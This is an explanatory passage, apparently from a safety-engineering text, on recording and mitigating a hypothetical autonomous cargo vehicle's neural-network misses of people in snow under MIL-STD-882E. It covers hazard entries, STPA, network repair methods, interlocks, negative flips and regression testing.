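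The training data do lack pictures of people in snow, but the engineer has not shown that adding them would end the misses, so the gap is not yet an established cause. If the developers add 1,000 such pictures and the network still misses people in snow, somebody might close the entry because the gap has been filled, even though the danger remains. To prevent this, the engineer should call the gap a suspected contributor and record the result that would confirm it. The entry also does not cover the ten misses without snow.

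Lists of root causes can hide the difference between a suspected cause and an established one. Nagy and Miller multiply their 31 causes by at least 15 weapon functions to get 465 combinations for assessors to consider. These combinations are useful as a checklist, but ticking one does not show that the cause contributed to the hazard. Green's list of causal factors includes both incomplete training data and prediction errors, although the first may cause the second.

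#### "Misclassification under condition X"

Devoid and Middendorf propose treating the wrong label as a starting point for risk analysis. They argue that a misclassification "by itself is a hazard source" that can contribute to other hazards. In their account of ordinary software safety, an error in the code is not a hazard by itself, but it makes the software return a result or command that sets off a hazardous mechanism and eventually a harmful outcome.

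One reason for the proposal, that AI components are nondeterministic, does not apply to the cargo vehicle's network, which always gives the same label for the same input. The other reason, that the probability of a misclassification is hard to determine, is better, as the effect of snow on the miss rate shows. Apart from these reasons, the proposal is practical because the engineer can now record the wrong labels already observed, while the search for a cause may never succeed.

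Under MIL-STD-882E, a misclassification fits best as a causal factor. The hazard is that the vehicle keeps driving towards a person, and a wrong label is one way this can happen. If the engineer listed every misclassification as a separate hazard, the database would fill with entries about the same danger.

Writing only "misclassification" could also end the investigation too early. Devoid and Middendorf avoid this by examining the component's role in the system, its operating conditions, its data and the model itself, and by treating deficiencies in any of these as further sources of hazard. The entry is even more useful if it states the condition under which the error occurs, as in "The network labels people lying partly covered by snow as vegetation." Car engineers would call this a functional insufficiency, with snow as its triggering condition.

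With this wording, the programme must define the condition, measure the miss rate under it and estimate how often the vehicle will meet it. The developers might then improve the network, protect people in some other way or keep the vehicle out of snow. For the six distant people, the condition might be appearing fewer than a certain number of pixels wide. The last four misses have no known condition, and the entry should say so, because leaving them out would make the investigation look more complete than it was.

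#### An unsafe control action

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method associated with the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, produces a different kind of entry. Green's slides include STPA in a summary of Leveson's lessons, one of which is that reliable software is not necessarily safe. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst lists a system's controllers and the commands they can give, then asks when giving or not giving a command would be dangerous.

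There are four basic possibilities. For the cargo vehicle's stop command, they could be:

- The software does not command a stop when a person is in the vehicle's path.
- It commands a sudden stop when another vehicle is following too closely.
- It commands a stop too late to avoid the person.
- It releases the brakes while the person is still in the path.

Each of these is an unsafe control action, and the analyst next looks for ways it could happen. The first could result from a wrong label, a thermal frame that is too dark or a broken cable. The last could happen if the network changed its label from "person" to "vegetation" after the vehicle had stopped. Any of these actions can occur without a broken component. The vehicle's software might follow its rules perfectly and still give no stop command, because it treats the person as vegetation.

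An entry of this kind commits the programme to making the vehicle stop for a person in its path, however the network labels that person, and to testing the whole vehicle. The programme could meet that commitment with a separate sensor, without changing the network. But the entry gives the network's developers little to work on, because "does not command a stop" would also be true if the brakes' control cable had never been connected to the computer. The engineer still has to record what led to the missing command.

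| Entry | What it commits the programme to do | Which of the 25 misses it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Defect in classifier" | Find and remove a defect | None for certain | Nobody has identified a defect |
| "Training data lack snow-covered people" | Add pictures, retrain and test | Up to 15 | The gap may not be the cause |
| "Misclassification of people partly covered by snow" | Measure the danger in snow and reduce it | 15 | Other conditions need their own entries |
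| "Software does not command a stop when a person is in the vehicle's path" | Make the whole vehicle stop | All 25, if the vehicle acts on the wrong labels | It does not explain the missing command |

The definition of a causal factor allows several mechanisms, so the engineer can use more than one of these entries. The engineer can record the unsafe control action as what the vehicle does wrong, the misclassifications as how this happens, and the gap in the training data as a suspected contributor. The engineer can then use the word "defect" only for the divisor.

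### The completed record

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The vehicle drives on towards a person in its path |
| Possible mishap | The vehicle runs the person over |
| Severity | Catastrophic, because the mishap could kill |
| Software function | Recognises people and commands a stop |
| Control category | 1: nothing else can detect the person and intervene |
| Software criticality index | 1 |
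| Level of rigor | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing; analysis of the weights incomplete |
| Unsafe control action | The software does not command a stop when a person is in the vehicle's path |
| Causal factors | The network labels people as vegetation: 15 test images with people partly covered by snow, 6 with distant people, 4 under unknown conditions |
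| Suspected contributor | No training images of people lying partly covered by snow; retraining has not yet tested this |
| Known defect | One thermal camera's software divided by 65,535 instead of 16,383, causing six other misses; corrected |
| Risk level | High, because no independent interlock exists |
| Status | Open; mitigation measures not yet selected |

Table B-I of the Department of Defense's standard sets the risk level. The risk is High if a software defect can lead directly to a catastrophic mishap, or if no working, independent interlock would prevent one. It is Serious if one interlock or human action remains, and Medium if two remain. The cargo vehicle has no interlock or human action that would prevent a mishap.

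The engineer should apply the table's interlock criteria to the 25 misses, even if the table is read as grading only defects, and note in the record that no defect is known. The number of interlocks matters to a person on the track, whatever the engineers call the misses. The table's lowest level includes a "software degradation" of a safety-critical function that does not qualify for a higher level, so a programme that refused to call the misses a defect might classify them as a degradation and record a Low risk for a vehicle that can run people over.

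The standard's other tables support the same level. Under Table VI, the incomplete analysis of the weights is enough for High. A rough estimate of probability also agrees. Suppose that the vehicle hits anyone in its path whom the network misses, and that a person missed in one picture is missed in all of them. A vehicle that met just one person in its path during its life would then have a 5.1% chance of a collision. Appendix A's example scale calls any probability from 1% to 10% "probable", which makes a catastrophic risk High. The risk would fall to Serious only if the probability dropped below 0.1%. Since

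0.001 / 0.051 ≈ 0.02,

no more than about one vehicle in 50 could ever meet a person in its path. People use these tracks, so the engineer can't assume that.

Before the vehicle operates near people, the official authorised to accept a High risk must formally accept it, and a user representative must agree. The programme can try to reduce the risk first.

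## Choosing a corrective action

The programme does not have to find a defect before it can make the cargo vehicle safer. Under paragraph 4.3.4 of MIL-STD-882E, the thing to eliminate is the hazard, which here is the vehicle driving on towards a person in its path. The engineer lists possible measures, estimates how much each would lower the risk, and records both in the hazard tracking system. The Department of Defense ranks measures from most to least effective, in what it calls the system safety design order of precedence:

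1. Choose a design that removes the hazard altogether.
2. Alter the design so that a mishap is less likely or less severe.
3. Add engineered features or devices, such as interlocks, that interrupt the events leading to a mishap.
4. Add devices that warn people.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

A programme moves down the list when a better kind of measure is not feasible. Most options for the cargo vehicle have an obvious place in this order, but retraining the network does not.

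### Removing the need to recognise people

The vehicle has to distinguish people from plants only because it drives through vegetation. If the army kept the tracks clear, the vehicle could stop for every object in its way, and the network's label would no longer matter. This could make all 25 misses harmless even if no one explained them, although the vehicle would still need to tell a person under snow from a snowdrift.

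Clearing the tracks would be expensive, and the grass would grow back. It also would not quite eliminate the hazard, because an obstacle detector can fail and somebody can step out too close to the vehicle. The Department of Defense reserves the probability level "Eliminated" for hazards that can no longer occur, so clearing the tracks counts as a design alteration. Carrying the supplies on an overhead cable would eliminate this hazard but create others.

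### Retraining with more images

Devoid and Middendorf expect engineers to reduce the risk from AI components mainly by updating the training data or adding guardrails, which are usually software controls that block unacceptable outputs. For the 15 people lying partly covered by snow, engineers would add similar pictures to the training data and retrain the network.

Retraining changes the weights, which the standard counts as software, so it seems to be a design alteration and would therefore rank above an interlock. The "training" at the bottom of the list refers to training people. Read literally, paragraph 4.3.4 seems to require interlocks only if a programme cannot feasibly alter the design, and retraining is nearly always feasible.

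But the ranking depends on design alterations working better than added devices. An engineer can calculate how much less force a lighter vehicle will hit someone with, but nobody can calculate in advance how many people a retrained network will recognise. The benefit of retraining also varies widely. Fahmy and colleagues' retraining removed about 81% of one network's misclassifications but only about 7% of another's. The engineer should therefore rank retraining by its expected effect, which the standard already requires the programme to estimate.

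That effect is too small here. Even if retraining corrected all 15 misses in snow and caused no regressions, the miss rate would be

10 / 491 ≈ 0.020, or 2.0%.

If each vehicle meets one person in its path during its life, as assumed earlier, the risk would still be High.

### Changing the weights directly

Retraining can take days, and it unintentionally changes the labels the network assigns to many images. Some researchers instead try to correct particular outputs by changing as few weights as possible, or by changing the weights as little as possible.

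#### A repair by hand

Take a single linear unit, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds the products. One input measures how clearly a picture shows a human outline, and the other measures how much leafy texture it contains. The weights are 0.3 and −0.6, and a positive score means "person". A picture of a person kneeling in grass has inputs of 1 and 2, so its score is

0.3 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.9,

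and the unit wrongly outputs "vegetation". To raise the score to 0.1, we need changes *a* and *b* to the two weights such that

*a* × 1 + *b* × 2 = 1.0.

Infinitely many pairs satisfy this equation. If we measure the size of a change by √(*a*² + *b*²), the smallest one is proportional to the inputs:

*a* = 1 / (1² + 2²) = 0.2 and *b* = 2 / (1² + 2²) = 0.4.

The new weights are 0.5 and −0.2, and the score is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the label is now "person".

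But a bush whose inputs are 1 and 1 used to score 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, which correctly meant "vegetation". It now scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the vehicle would stop for it.

We could also require the bush to score −0.1 or less. The smallest change that satisfies both requirements is *a* = −0.6 and *b* = 0.8, which makes the weights −0.3 and 0.2. The person in the grass then scores 0.1 and the bush −0.1. But a human outline now counts as evidence against a person. Someone standing in the open, with inputs of 3 and 1, used to score 0.3 and now scores −0.7, so the vehicle would drive into them.

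#### Provable repair

Real networks are harder to repair because many of their units pass on positive numbers but replace negative ones with zero. If such a unit receives −0.2, adding 0.1 doesn't change its output, but adding 0.3 raises its output to 0.1. With many such units, finding the smallest change becomes impractical.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) avoids the problem by making two copies of the network. The first keeps the original weights and determines which units are on. The second uses those on/off settings to calculate the output. Changing the weights in one layer of the second copy doesn't switch any unit on or off, so the scores change in proportion to the change in weights, as they did in the single unit. Each requirement, such as a higher score for "person" than for "vegetation", therefore becomes a linear inequality. Linear programming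 then finds the smallest change to that layer that satisfies all the inequalities, or proves that none exists.

The "smallest" change can mean the one with the smallest total across all weights, or the one that keeps the largest change to any single weight as small as possible. For the person kneeling in the grass, minimizing the total would raise only the second weight, by 0.5, while minimizing the largest change would raise both weights by 1/3.

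The method can also cover infinitely many inputs, such as every mixture of a clear picture and a foggy copy of it. As the fog increases, the scores change along a series of straight segments. If both ends of a segment meet the requirement, so does every mixture between them.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on three networks:

| Network | Inputs to repair | Effect on similar inputs | Effect on other inputs |
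|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, which classifies photographs | 752 difficult photographs, of which it had classified 18.6% correctly | Not measured | Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points |
| Digit classifier | 100 lines between clear and foggy digits | Accuracy on new foggy digits rose from 19.5% to 62.4% | Accuracy on clear digits fell by 2.4 points |
| Aircraft collision-avoidance network | Ten flat slices of its input space that contained unsafe advice | 5,176 of 5,466 other unsafe outputs became safe | All 5,466 correct outputs stayed correct |

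The repaired networks handled every input in the second column correctly, as the method guarantees. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of images, also corrected all 752 photographs but lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 13 points. In the aircraft network, it made 650 correct outputs incorrect. On the digits, however, fine-tuning with well-chosen settings raised accuracy on new foggy images to 79.5% and reduced accuracy on clear ones by only 3.2 points.

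The guarantee applies only to the specified inputs. An engineer might be able to make the network label all 25 stored pictures correctly, including the six of distant people who appear too small for anyone to recognise. For those six, the network would only have memorised the answers. The vehicle's software would also have to run both copies of the network, which adds code to check.

#### Searching for better weights

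*Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) searches for new weights by trial and error. It considers only the weights leading into the final layer. For each one, it measures how strongly the loss on the misclassified image depends on that weight and how much the weight contributed to the output. It selects the weights that no other weight beats on both measures.

The tool then tries 100 sets of new values for these weights. At each step, every set moves towards the best values it has found so far and the best that any set has found, a technique called particle swarm optimisation. The tool scores a set by

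(patched + 1) / (loss on wrong images + 1) + (intact + 1) / (loss on correct images + 1),

where "patched" is the number of misclassified images that the new values correct, and "intact" is the number of 200 correctly classified images that remain correct.

When the researchers asked the tool to correct one image, it succeeded in 20% to 63% of runs, depending on the network. With randomly chosen weights, it never succeeded. In a CIFAR-10 classifier that often labelled cats as dogs, the tool reduced that mistake by 21.3% on test images but caused more dogs to be misclassified. On average, it corrected the labels of 90 cats and 13 dogs but introduced new errors for 6 cats and 51 dogs. Across all ten categories, it corrected 106 images and introduced 98 new errors. Retraining on the same few images corrected 549 and introduced 452 new errors, so it produced a larger net gain but disrupted far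 more correct classifications.

Repeated repairs can also reduce accuracy on other images. In a fully trained classifier, it fell from 72.3% to 70.0% after the tool corrected 15 of 20 images one after another. Sohn and colleagues conclude that such repairs change which inputs a network classifies correctly without adding to what it has learned, and recommend them only until developers can retrain the network properly.

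For the cargo vehicle, a shift towards "person" might be welcome, but the developers could achieve it more simply by lowering the vehicle's threshold for stopping to a 10% probability of "person". The vehicle would then stop for the person kneeling in the grass. A programmer could easily read or reverse that change, although the developers would first have to measure how many bushes it would make the vehicle stop for.

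#### What repair can do now

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo et al., 2025) compared 16 repair methods on five image classifiers. Methods that retrain or adjust the whole network raised accuracy by an average of 0.17% of its original value. Methods that target particular layers lowered it by 0.50%, and those that target neurons by 1.01%. One method, Arachne, corrected 12.7% of a small digit classifier's mistakes on new images, but only 0.34% of the mistakes made by a 249-layer ImageNet network. No method achieved the best repairs while also raising accuracy and avoiding harm to robustness, fairness and previously correct labels. The paper also cites interviews in which practitioners said they do not use these methods, partly because they fear such side effects.

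Language models have since become good at repairing some networks directly. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained small networks to decide which radiotherapy requests a physicist should check. They planted flaws in 18 of the networks through the training data, then gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the weights and the written rules. It identified the broken rule in 16 networks and repaired all 16, changing a median of 3 of the 433 weights. Fourteen of the repairs broke none of about 420,000 test decisions.

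However, some repairs used weights of 100,000 or more, which were too large for the 16-bit arithmetic that often makes networks run faster. In that format, most of these networks sent every request to automatic planning, including those that needed a physicist. An engineer therefore has to test a repair in the number format that the vehicle uses.

Larger networks can sometimes be repaired too, if the original weights were sound. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) planted two or three reversible bugs in each of 42 public networks with up to 230 million weights. The best AI agent, built on GPT-6.2 Astra, recovered 80% of the lost performance on average, while most models recovered between 10% and 38%. Agents usually located the bugs but often undid correct edits because the score had not yet improved. Fixing only one bug recovered less than 20% of the loss, so an engineer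 who tests each change separately could likewise reject part of a correct repair.

Repairing what a larger network has learned from bad data is harder. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), networks had learned to call several similar dog breeds by the wrong name. Of 36 scored attempts to repair such networks, 13 passed, and many repairs removed only part of the damage. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) found that agents could not yet patch language models or distinguish an impossible edit from a difficult one. Linear programming can make that distinction, but only for a single layer and a stated set of requirements.

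### Whether a successful repair proves there was a fault

If changing three weights stops a network from missing people in snow, it doesn't follow that those weights were the fault, although programmers often reason this way about lines of code. Sohn and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a misbehaving network contains a fault. They point out that people put faults into code, whereas a network's misbehaviour emerges from training and developers expect some of it.

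The usual reply is that many different changes correct the same output, so no single one is the correction. Sotoudeh and Thakur, for example, found a successful repair for the 752 photographs in each of seven layers. Nusrat and Nusrat repaired the same networks by changing a few weights or, with fine-tuning, nearly all of them. A correction can also be made outside the weights. Lowering the threshold in the code to 10% would make the cargo vehicle stop for the same pictures as adding 2.2 to every "person" score.

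This reply isn't enough by itself, because ordinary faults can have several repairs too. The lift's programmer could fix the controller's fault by writing `load >= 1000` or `load > 999`. But the scale reports whole kilograms, so both repairs give the same answer for every load, and the requirement determines the correct answer. Different repairs to the linear unit give the same answer for the person in the grass but different answers for the bush and the person standing in the open. Choosing between them is a new design decision, since there is no correct version to restore.

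A repair can also work without removing the original fault. Nusrat and Nusrat had put the flaws in the training data, yet editing the weights corrected the networks' decisions. An engineer who blamed the weights and left the data unchanged would get the same flaw in the next network trained on it.

The argument from repairability also proves too much, because if every model that someone can improve has a fault, then nearly every model has one. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), for example, describes an experiment by Takehi and colleagues in which a language model edited 0.016% of a smaller model's weights and raised the smaller model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The same paper warns that a successful edit may come from search rather than understanding, in which case we learn little from it about why the network did badly.

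A repair is still informative if it generalises. If a small change lets the network recognise other people kneeling in tall grass and causes no regressions, the original miss was avoidable. The engineer can record that better weights were available without calling the old ones defective.

### Adding interlocks

An interlock can prevent harm without any change to the network. Suppose the programme fits a short-range radar that stops the vehicle when it receives a stronger echo than grass would produce. The radar has its own processor and its own connection to the brakes, so it does not depend on the camera or the network. Under Table B-I of MIL-STD-882E, the risk falls from High to Serious because one independent interlock remains when the network misses someone.

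The programme then adds a bumper that cuts the motor and applies the brakes when it meets more resistance than grass gives. If the vehicle is slow enough for this to prevent a death, two independent interlocks remain and the risk falls to Medium, even though the network still misses 5.1% of the people in the test.

Table B-I counts interlocks but does not measure how well they work. With the earlier estimate of one encounter per vehicle, a Serious risk rating requires the chance of a collision to be below 0.1%. The radar would therefore have to miss fewer than about 2% of the people whom the network misses. A Medium rating requires a chance below one in a million, so the radar and bumper could both fail for only about one in 50,000 of those people.

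The interlocks also have to work in the conditions where the network fails. A radar that misses 4% of all people would miss about one of the 25 if its mistakes were independent of the network's. But 4% of 491 people is about 20, so a radar that has trouble detecting people lying in snow could miss all 15 of them. Testers cannot check this with stored photographs and would have to stage the scenes with dummies. A second network trained on the same pictures would be an even less reliable safeguard, since it would also have learned nothing about people in snow.

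With only the radar interlock, the network's criticality index would probably still be 1, so the incomplete analysis of the weights would keep the network's contribution to risk at High. If the programme adds the second interlock and the motor runs only when both permit it, the programme could argue for control category 3, which would remove the need for code analysis.

### Limiting where and how fast the vehicle drives

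The programme could keep the vehicle out of snow, which would address 15 of the misses while the restriction held. The measure's place in the order depends on how the programme enforces it. A sensor that detects snow and prevents the vehicle from moving is an engineered device, while an instruction in the operating manual is a procedure. Devoid and Middendorf recommend guardrails that stop a system from operating outside its training conditions. The vehicle would also need a safe response to snow that begins during a journey.

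A lower speed could deal with the six distant people, since each would look larger as the vehicle approached. Suppose that the network reliably recognises these people from 30 metres away, and that the vehicle takes one second to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s². At 15 m/s it would need

15 × 1 + 15² / (2 × 4) ≈ 43 metres

to stop, which is too far. At 10 m/s it would need only 10 + 12.5 = 22.5 metres. A built-in speed limit is a design alteration, and it would also make any collision less severe. Giving the network larger pictures might address the same six misses at full speed, but the developers would probably have to retrain it and fit a faster processor.

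### Warning people and training operators

A horn and flashing lights might get someone on the track to move, but they would do little for a person lying injured or asleep in the snow. A horn that sounded only when the network recognised a person would stay silent for all 25, so it would have to sound continuously or respond to a separate sensor.

The programme could also train a remote operator to watch the video and stop the vehicle. Under Table B-I, a human action can replace an interlock, so this could lower the risk to Serious on paper. But the operator in Tempe was sitting in the car and still failed to stop it. The Department of Defense advises against relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment when a mishap could kill, and says that no amount of training or warning can move a hazard to "Eliminated".

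### Choosing measures for the 25 misses

| Measure | Place in the order | Which misses it could address |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the tracks and stop for every object | Design alteration | Up to 25 |
| Retrain with pictures of people in snow | Design alteration, with an uncertain effect | Up to 15 |
| Change the weights directly | Design alteration, with an uncertain effect | Up to 19: those in snow and the four unexplained |
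| Stop at a lower probability of "person" | Design alteration | The person kneeling in the grass and any others above the new threshold |
| Drive more slowly or use larger pictures | Design alteration | The 6 distant people |
| Add the radar and the bumper | Engineered devices | Up to 25, if they work in the same conditions |
| Keep the vehicle out of snow | Engineered device or procedure | 15 |
| Sound a horn continuously | Warning device | Anyone able to hear it and move |
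| Train a remote operator | Training | Any whom the operator sees in time |

The four unexplained misses are a reason to choose measures that work whatever the cause. Retraining on snow pictures probably won't help with them, and nobody knows which other pictures to add. Keeping the tracks clear or installing reliable interlocks could protect those four people even if the engineer never discovers why the network missed them.

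The army decides it cannot keep the tracks clear, so the programme chooses the radar, the bumper and a speed limit, and fits a device that keeps the vehicle out of snow until a retrained network has passed its tests. The engineer records these as the selected mitigation measures but leaves the hazard open, because the standard requires the programme to verify that each measure is in place and validate that it works.

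## Checking that the correction worked

Installing a correction does not show that it worked. By November 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, said it had updated every vehicle affected by a defect that could make its cars pass stopped school buses. A year later the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 of its vehicles because the violations had continued, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents happened after the update. The regulator has not yet determined the causes, which may not involve learned behaviour.

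An inspector can easily confirm that the radar, the bumper and the new weights are in place on the cargo vehicle. It is harder to tell whether the retrained network is better than the old one, because retraining can make a network worse at things it used to do well.

### Why retraining can undo earlier successes

Once the lift's programmer has added the missing equals sign, the controller will refuse a load of 1,000 kg until somebody edits that line again. The programmer can also list every function that uses the variable `overloaded` and test those. In Appendix B of MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense advises engineers to do this kind of tracing by mapping each safety-significant function to the module of code that implements it. The appendix lists both limited and "100 percent" regression testing among the possible tests. Limited testing makes sense if a change can affect only a few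 modules.

The cargo vehicle's network uses the same file of weights to recognise a person in snow and a person on bare ground. Suppose the developers add training pictures of snow-covered bushes as well as people, so that the network does not treat everything white as a person. A training step on one of these bushes raises a weight in the "vegetation" score by 0.05. In a picture of a person on a dry track, the input to that weight is 2.0, so the "vegetation" score rises by 0.10. If "person" had been ahead by 1.50 to 1.45, the network now misses that person, although the training step had nothing to do with dry tracks.

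Chance also affects which rule a network learns. Developers who train a network from scratch start with random weights, and different starting weights lead to different rules. The order of the pictures matters too, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Developers can make a training run repeatable by fixing the starting weights and the order, but adding a thousand snow pictures still changes most of the batches.

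### Counting negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an image a negative flip if the old network classified it correctly and the new one does not. A positive flip is the reverse. They define

negative flip rate = negative flips / all test images.

Average accuracy doesn't show these flips. Two copies of ResNet-152, an image classifier, that differed only in their starting weights each classified 78.3% of ImageNet test images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4%. If half of the disagreements were negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images without improving average accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet with the far more accurate ResNet-152 produced a negative flip rate of about 3%.

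Yan and colleagues also measured what happens when developers retrain a network or give it more images:

| Change | Old error rate | New error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train again on the same images | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| The same, with focal distillation | 30.24% | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| The same, with 16 networks averaged in each version | 26.07% | 25.98% | 1.70% |
| Double the training images, starting from random weights | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% |
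| Double the training images, starting from the old weights | 28.58% | 24.92% | 3.28% |

Focal distillation adds a penalty to the loss when the new network's scores differ from the old network's. In the version shown here, the penalty counts six times as much for training images that the old network classified correctly, so training pushes the new network less strongly to copy the old one's mistakes. This method reduced flips but slightly raised the error rate. Averaging 16 networks reduced both flips and errors, but it requires 16 times as much computation for each picture the vehicle processes. Starting from the old weights also reduced flips, but it lost some of the improvement in accuracy.

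#### Newer measurements

More recent studies have found the same problem, which can be worse when developers add labels. For *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), Ricci, Biondi and colleagues trained an old network on half of ImageNet's categories and a new one on all of them. Negative flips made up 9.15% of all the test images from the original categories. Their method gives the original categories a wider margin over other categories during training and penalises departures from the correct outputs of two earlier networks. It reduced the rate to about 6%, and one version did so without raising the overall error rate. When they retrained only the last layer of a more modern network on another dataset, the method reduced the rate from 7.08% to 3.26%. The method requires developers to train an additional network and tune the size of the margin. The cargo vehicle's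 developers would face this problem if they added a third label, such as "snowdrift".

Changing the training examples can by itself change many predicted labels. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, repeatedly trained small networks on random resamples of the same chemistry data. Between two of these networks, accuracy differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but 8.0% to 21.8% of individual labels changed, in either direction. Averaging networks with different starting weights did not reliably reduce these changes, because the networks had all learned from the same resample. Averaging networks trained on different resamples reduced them by 40% to 54%. This fits Yan and colleagues' finding that averaging reduced negative flips less when the new version had more training images. Negative flips fell from 3.98%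 to 2.75% in that test, although it also averaged fewer networks.

If engineers could predict which images will flip, they could check only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) looked for warning signs in six updates of language models. The new versions were better on average but got some questions wrong that the old versions had answered correctly. One, for instance, changed its answer for the loudest animal on Earth from the blue whale to the howler monkey. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions, but other signals often helped more with code, and no signal was best in every case. Engineers may be able to use such signals to decide which images to check first, but the signals do not justify skipping the rest.

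Developers also cannot simply forbid regressions. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, tried this at Fujitsu with a network that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes. They edited its weights directly, and in some runs they scored an edit zero if it made the network misclassify even one image in the search that it had previously classified correctly. When they tried to prevent every regression on both the training and test images, they could repair almost nothing, perhaps one image or none. Partly hidden cars were especially difficult, which is discouraging for a vehicle that has to find people under snow. They also warn that it is hard to guarantee that no regressions will occur on images outside the test.

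### Regressions in ordinary software

Ordinary software has regressions too. A repair can introduce a new fault, and changing one function can break another that nobody knew depended on it. Large programs can be so entangled that engineers have to retest everything. In these respects, retraining differs only in degree. The entanglement is nearly complete, and regressions are a normal result of an update rather than a sign of carelessness.

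If the developers rebuild the lift's program from the same source code, it will refuse the same loads as before. But retraining a network with the same program and images can change its labels, unless the developers also fix every random choice. When Yan and colleagues retrained a network on the same images, the new network mislabelled some images that the old one had labelled correctly, amounting to 6.44% of the test set.

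Regressions can also be harder to undo after retraining than after a code repair. If a repair to the lift's code breaks something else, a programmer can usually find the line responsible and rewrite it without losing the repair. After retraining, the same changes to the weights may produce both the corrections and the regressions, so there may be no separate mistake to remove. Conventional software can have the same problem on a smaller scale, for example when an engineer adjusts a shared table of braking values by trial and error.

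### Thirteen corrections and five new misses

The cargo vehicle's developers retrain the network with snow pictures and run both versions on the 491 test images:

| | New network: "person" | New network: "vegetation" |
|---|---|---|
| Old network: "person" | 461 | 5 |
| Old network: "vegetation" | 13 | 12 |

Retraining has corrected 13 of the 25 misses and created five new ones, which leaves

(25 − 13 + 5) / 491 = 17 / 491 ≈ 0.035, or 3.5%.

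The negative flip rate is 5/491, or about 1%, but the old network recognised five of the 17 people whom the new one misses.

The miss rate has fallen from 5.1% to 3.5%, but the new network may just have been lucky with these 491 people. An exact sign test can check this. It ignores the 473 images on which the networks agree, since they do not favour either one. If the two networks were equally good on pictures of this kind, each of the other 18 images would be as likely to be a correction as a regression, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of 13 or more heads in 18 tosses is

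(8,568 + 3,060 + 816 + 153 + 18 + 1) / 262,144 ≈ 0.048,

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get 13, 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18 heads, and 262,144 is 2¹⁸. The new network could equally have turned out worse, so a two-sided test doubles this to *p* ≈ 0.10. Two equally good networks would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten.

The gain could therefore be due to chance, though the test does not show that it is. A test twice as large with the same proportions, 26 corrections against 10 regressions, would give *p* ≈ 0.01.

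Suppose all 13 corrections show people in snow and none of the five new misses does. For snow alone the split is 13 to 0, which would happen by chance only about once in 4,000 times. But the engineer singled out snow because the old network missed so many of these particular people, so a fair comparison requires new pictures. Some of those misses may have been peculiar to that network, and another network might have avoided them even without snow pictures in its training set.

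#### Recording the new misses

The five new misses need their own causal entries. Recording only a net gain of eight from the 13 corrections would hide them, and recognising one person in snow does not make another person on a dry track safer. The engineer looks for a shared condition, as with the original 25. If three of the five people wear pale clothes, for example, the snow-covered bushes in the new training set are a suspected contributor. If the other two have nothing visible in common, the engineer should record the condition as unknown.

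Each entry also has to name the version of the network. The new version misses two people in snow, six in the distance, four under the old unknown conditions and the five new cases. If the programme goes back to the old weights, the five new misses will disappear and the 13 corrected ones will return.

### Closing the item

To close the entry for people in snow, the programme needs evidence that the retrained network recognises them reliably and has not become dangerous elsewhere. The engineer could proceed as follows:

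1. Store the exact version under test, including its images, labels, training program, settings and final weights. The weights need their own copy because training again may not reproduce them. The engineer then checks that the vehicle loads the same file.
2. Set the pass mark before running the test. If the network misses nobody in 300 independent pictures, the engineer can be 95% confident that its miss rate under those conditions is below about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.
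3. Take fresh pictures of people lying partly covered by snow, with different people, clothes, places and depths of snow. Three hundred frames of one person in one snowdrift would not count as 300 independent pictures.
4. Keep these pictures out of training and out of the choice between versions. If the developers retrain ten times and pick the network that does best on the test, part of its success will be luck, even though it never trained on those pictures.
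5. Compare the old and new networks case by case, and examine every negative flip.
6. Retest the whole function. This includes people on bare ground, at night and in the distance, and also vegetation, because the original test could not detect needless stops. Testers then run the complete vehicle towards dummies, including some that recreate the five new misses, to see whether the radar and bumper stop it.

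These steps can show that this network is safer in snow, but not that the snow pictures made it safer. To confirm the suspected contributor in the hazard record, the developers would still need to train several networks with the snow pictures and several without them. The programme can close the entry before that result is available, since the people on the track depend on the network in the vehicle.

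If the new network fails on the fresh pictures of snow, the device that keeps the vehicle out of snow has to stay on. If it passes but the five new misses reflect a common situation, the programme might keep the old network, restrict the vehicle further or retrain again.

The same tests need to be repeated after any later retraining. The Department of Defense requires programmes to keep managing hazards after a system enters service, and to have procedures, such as configuration control, that inform risk managers of changes. For a trained network, these procedures have to cover changes to images and labels as well as code, because an apparently harmless addition to the training set could bring back the misses in snow.

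### What "Eliminated" would require

Closing the entry for snow does not eliminate the hazard. In MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense defines "Eliminated", the lowest probability level, as "incapable of occurrence". A mishap with a probability just below one in a million is still classed as "Improbable".

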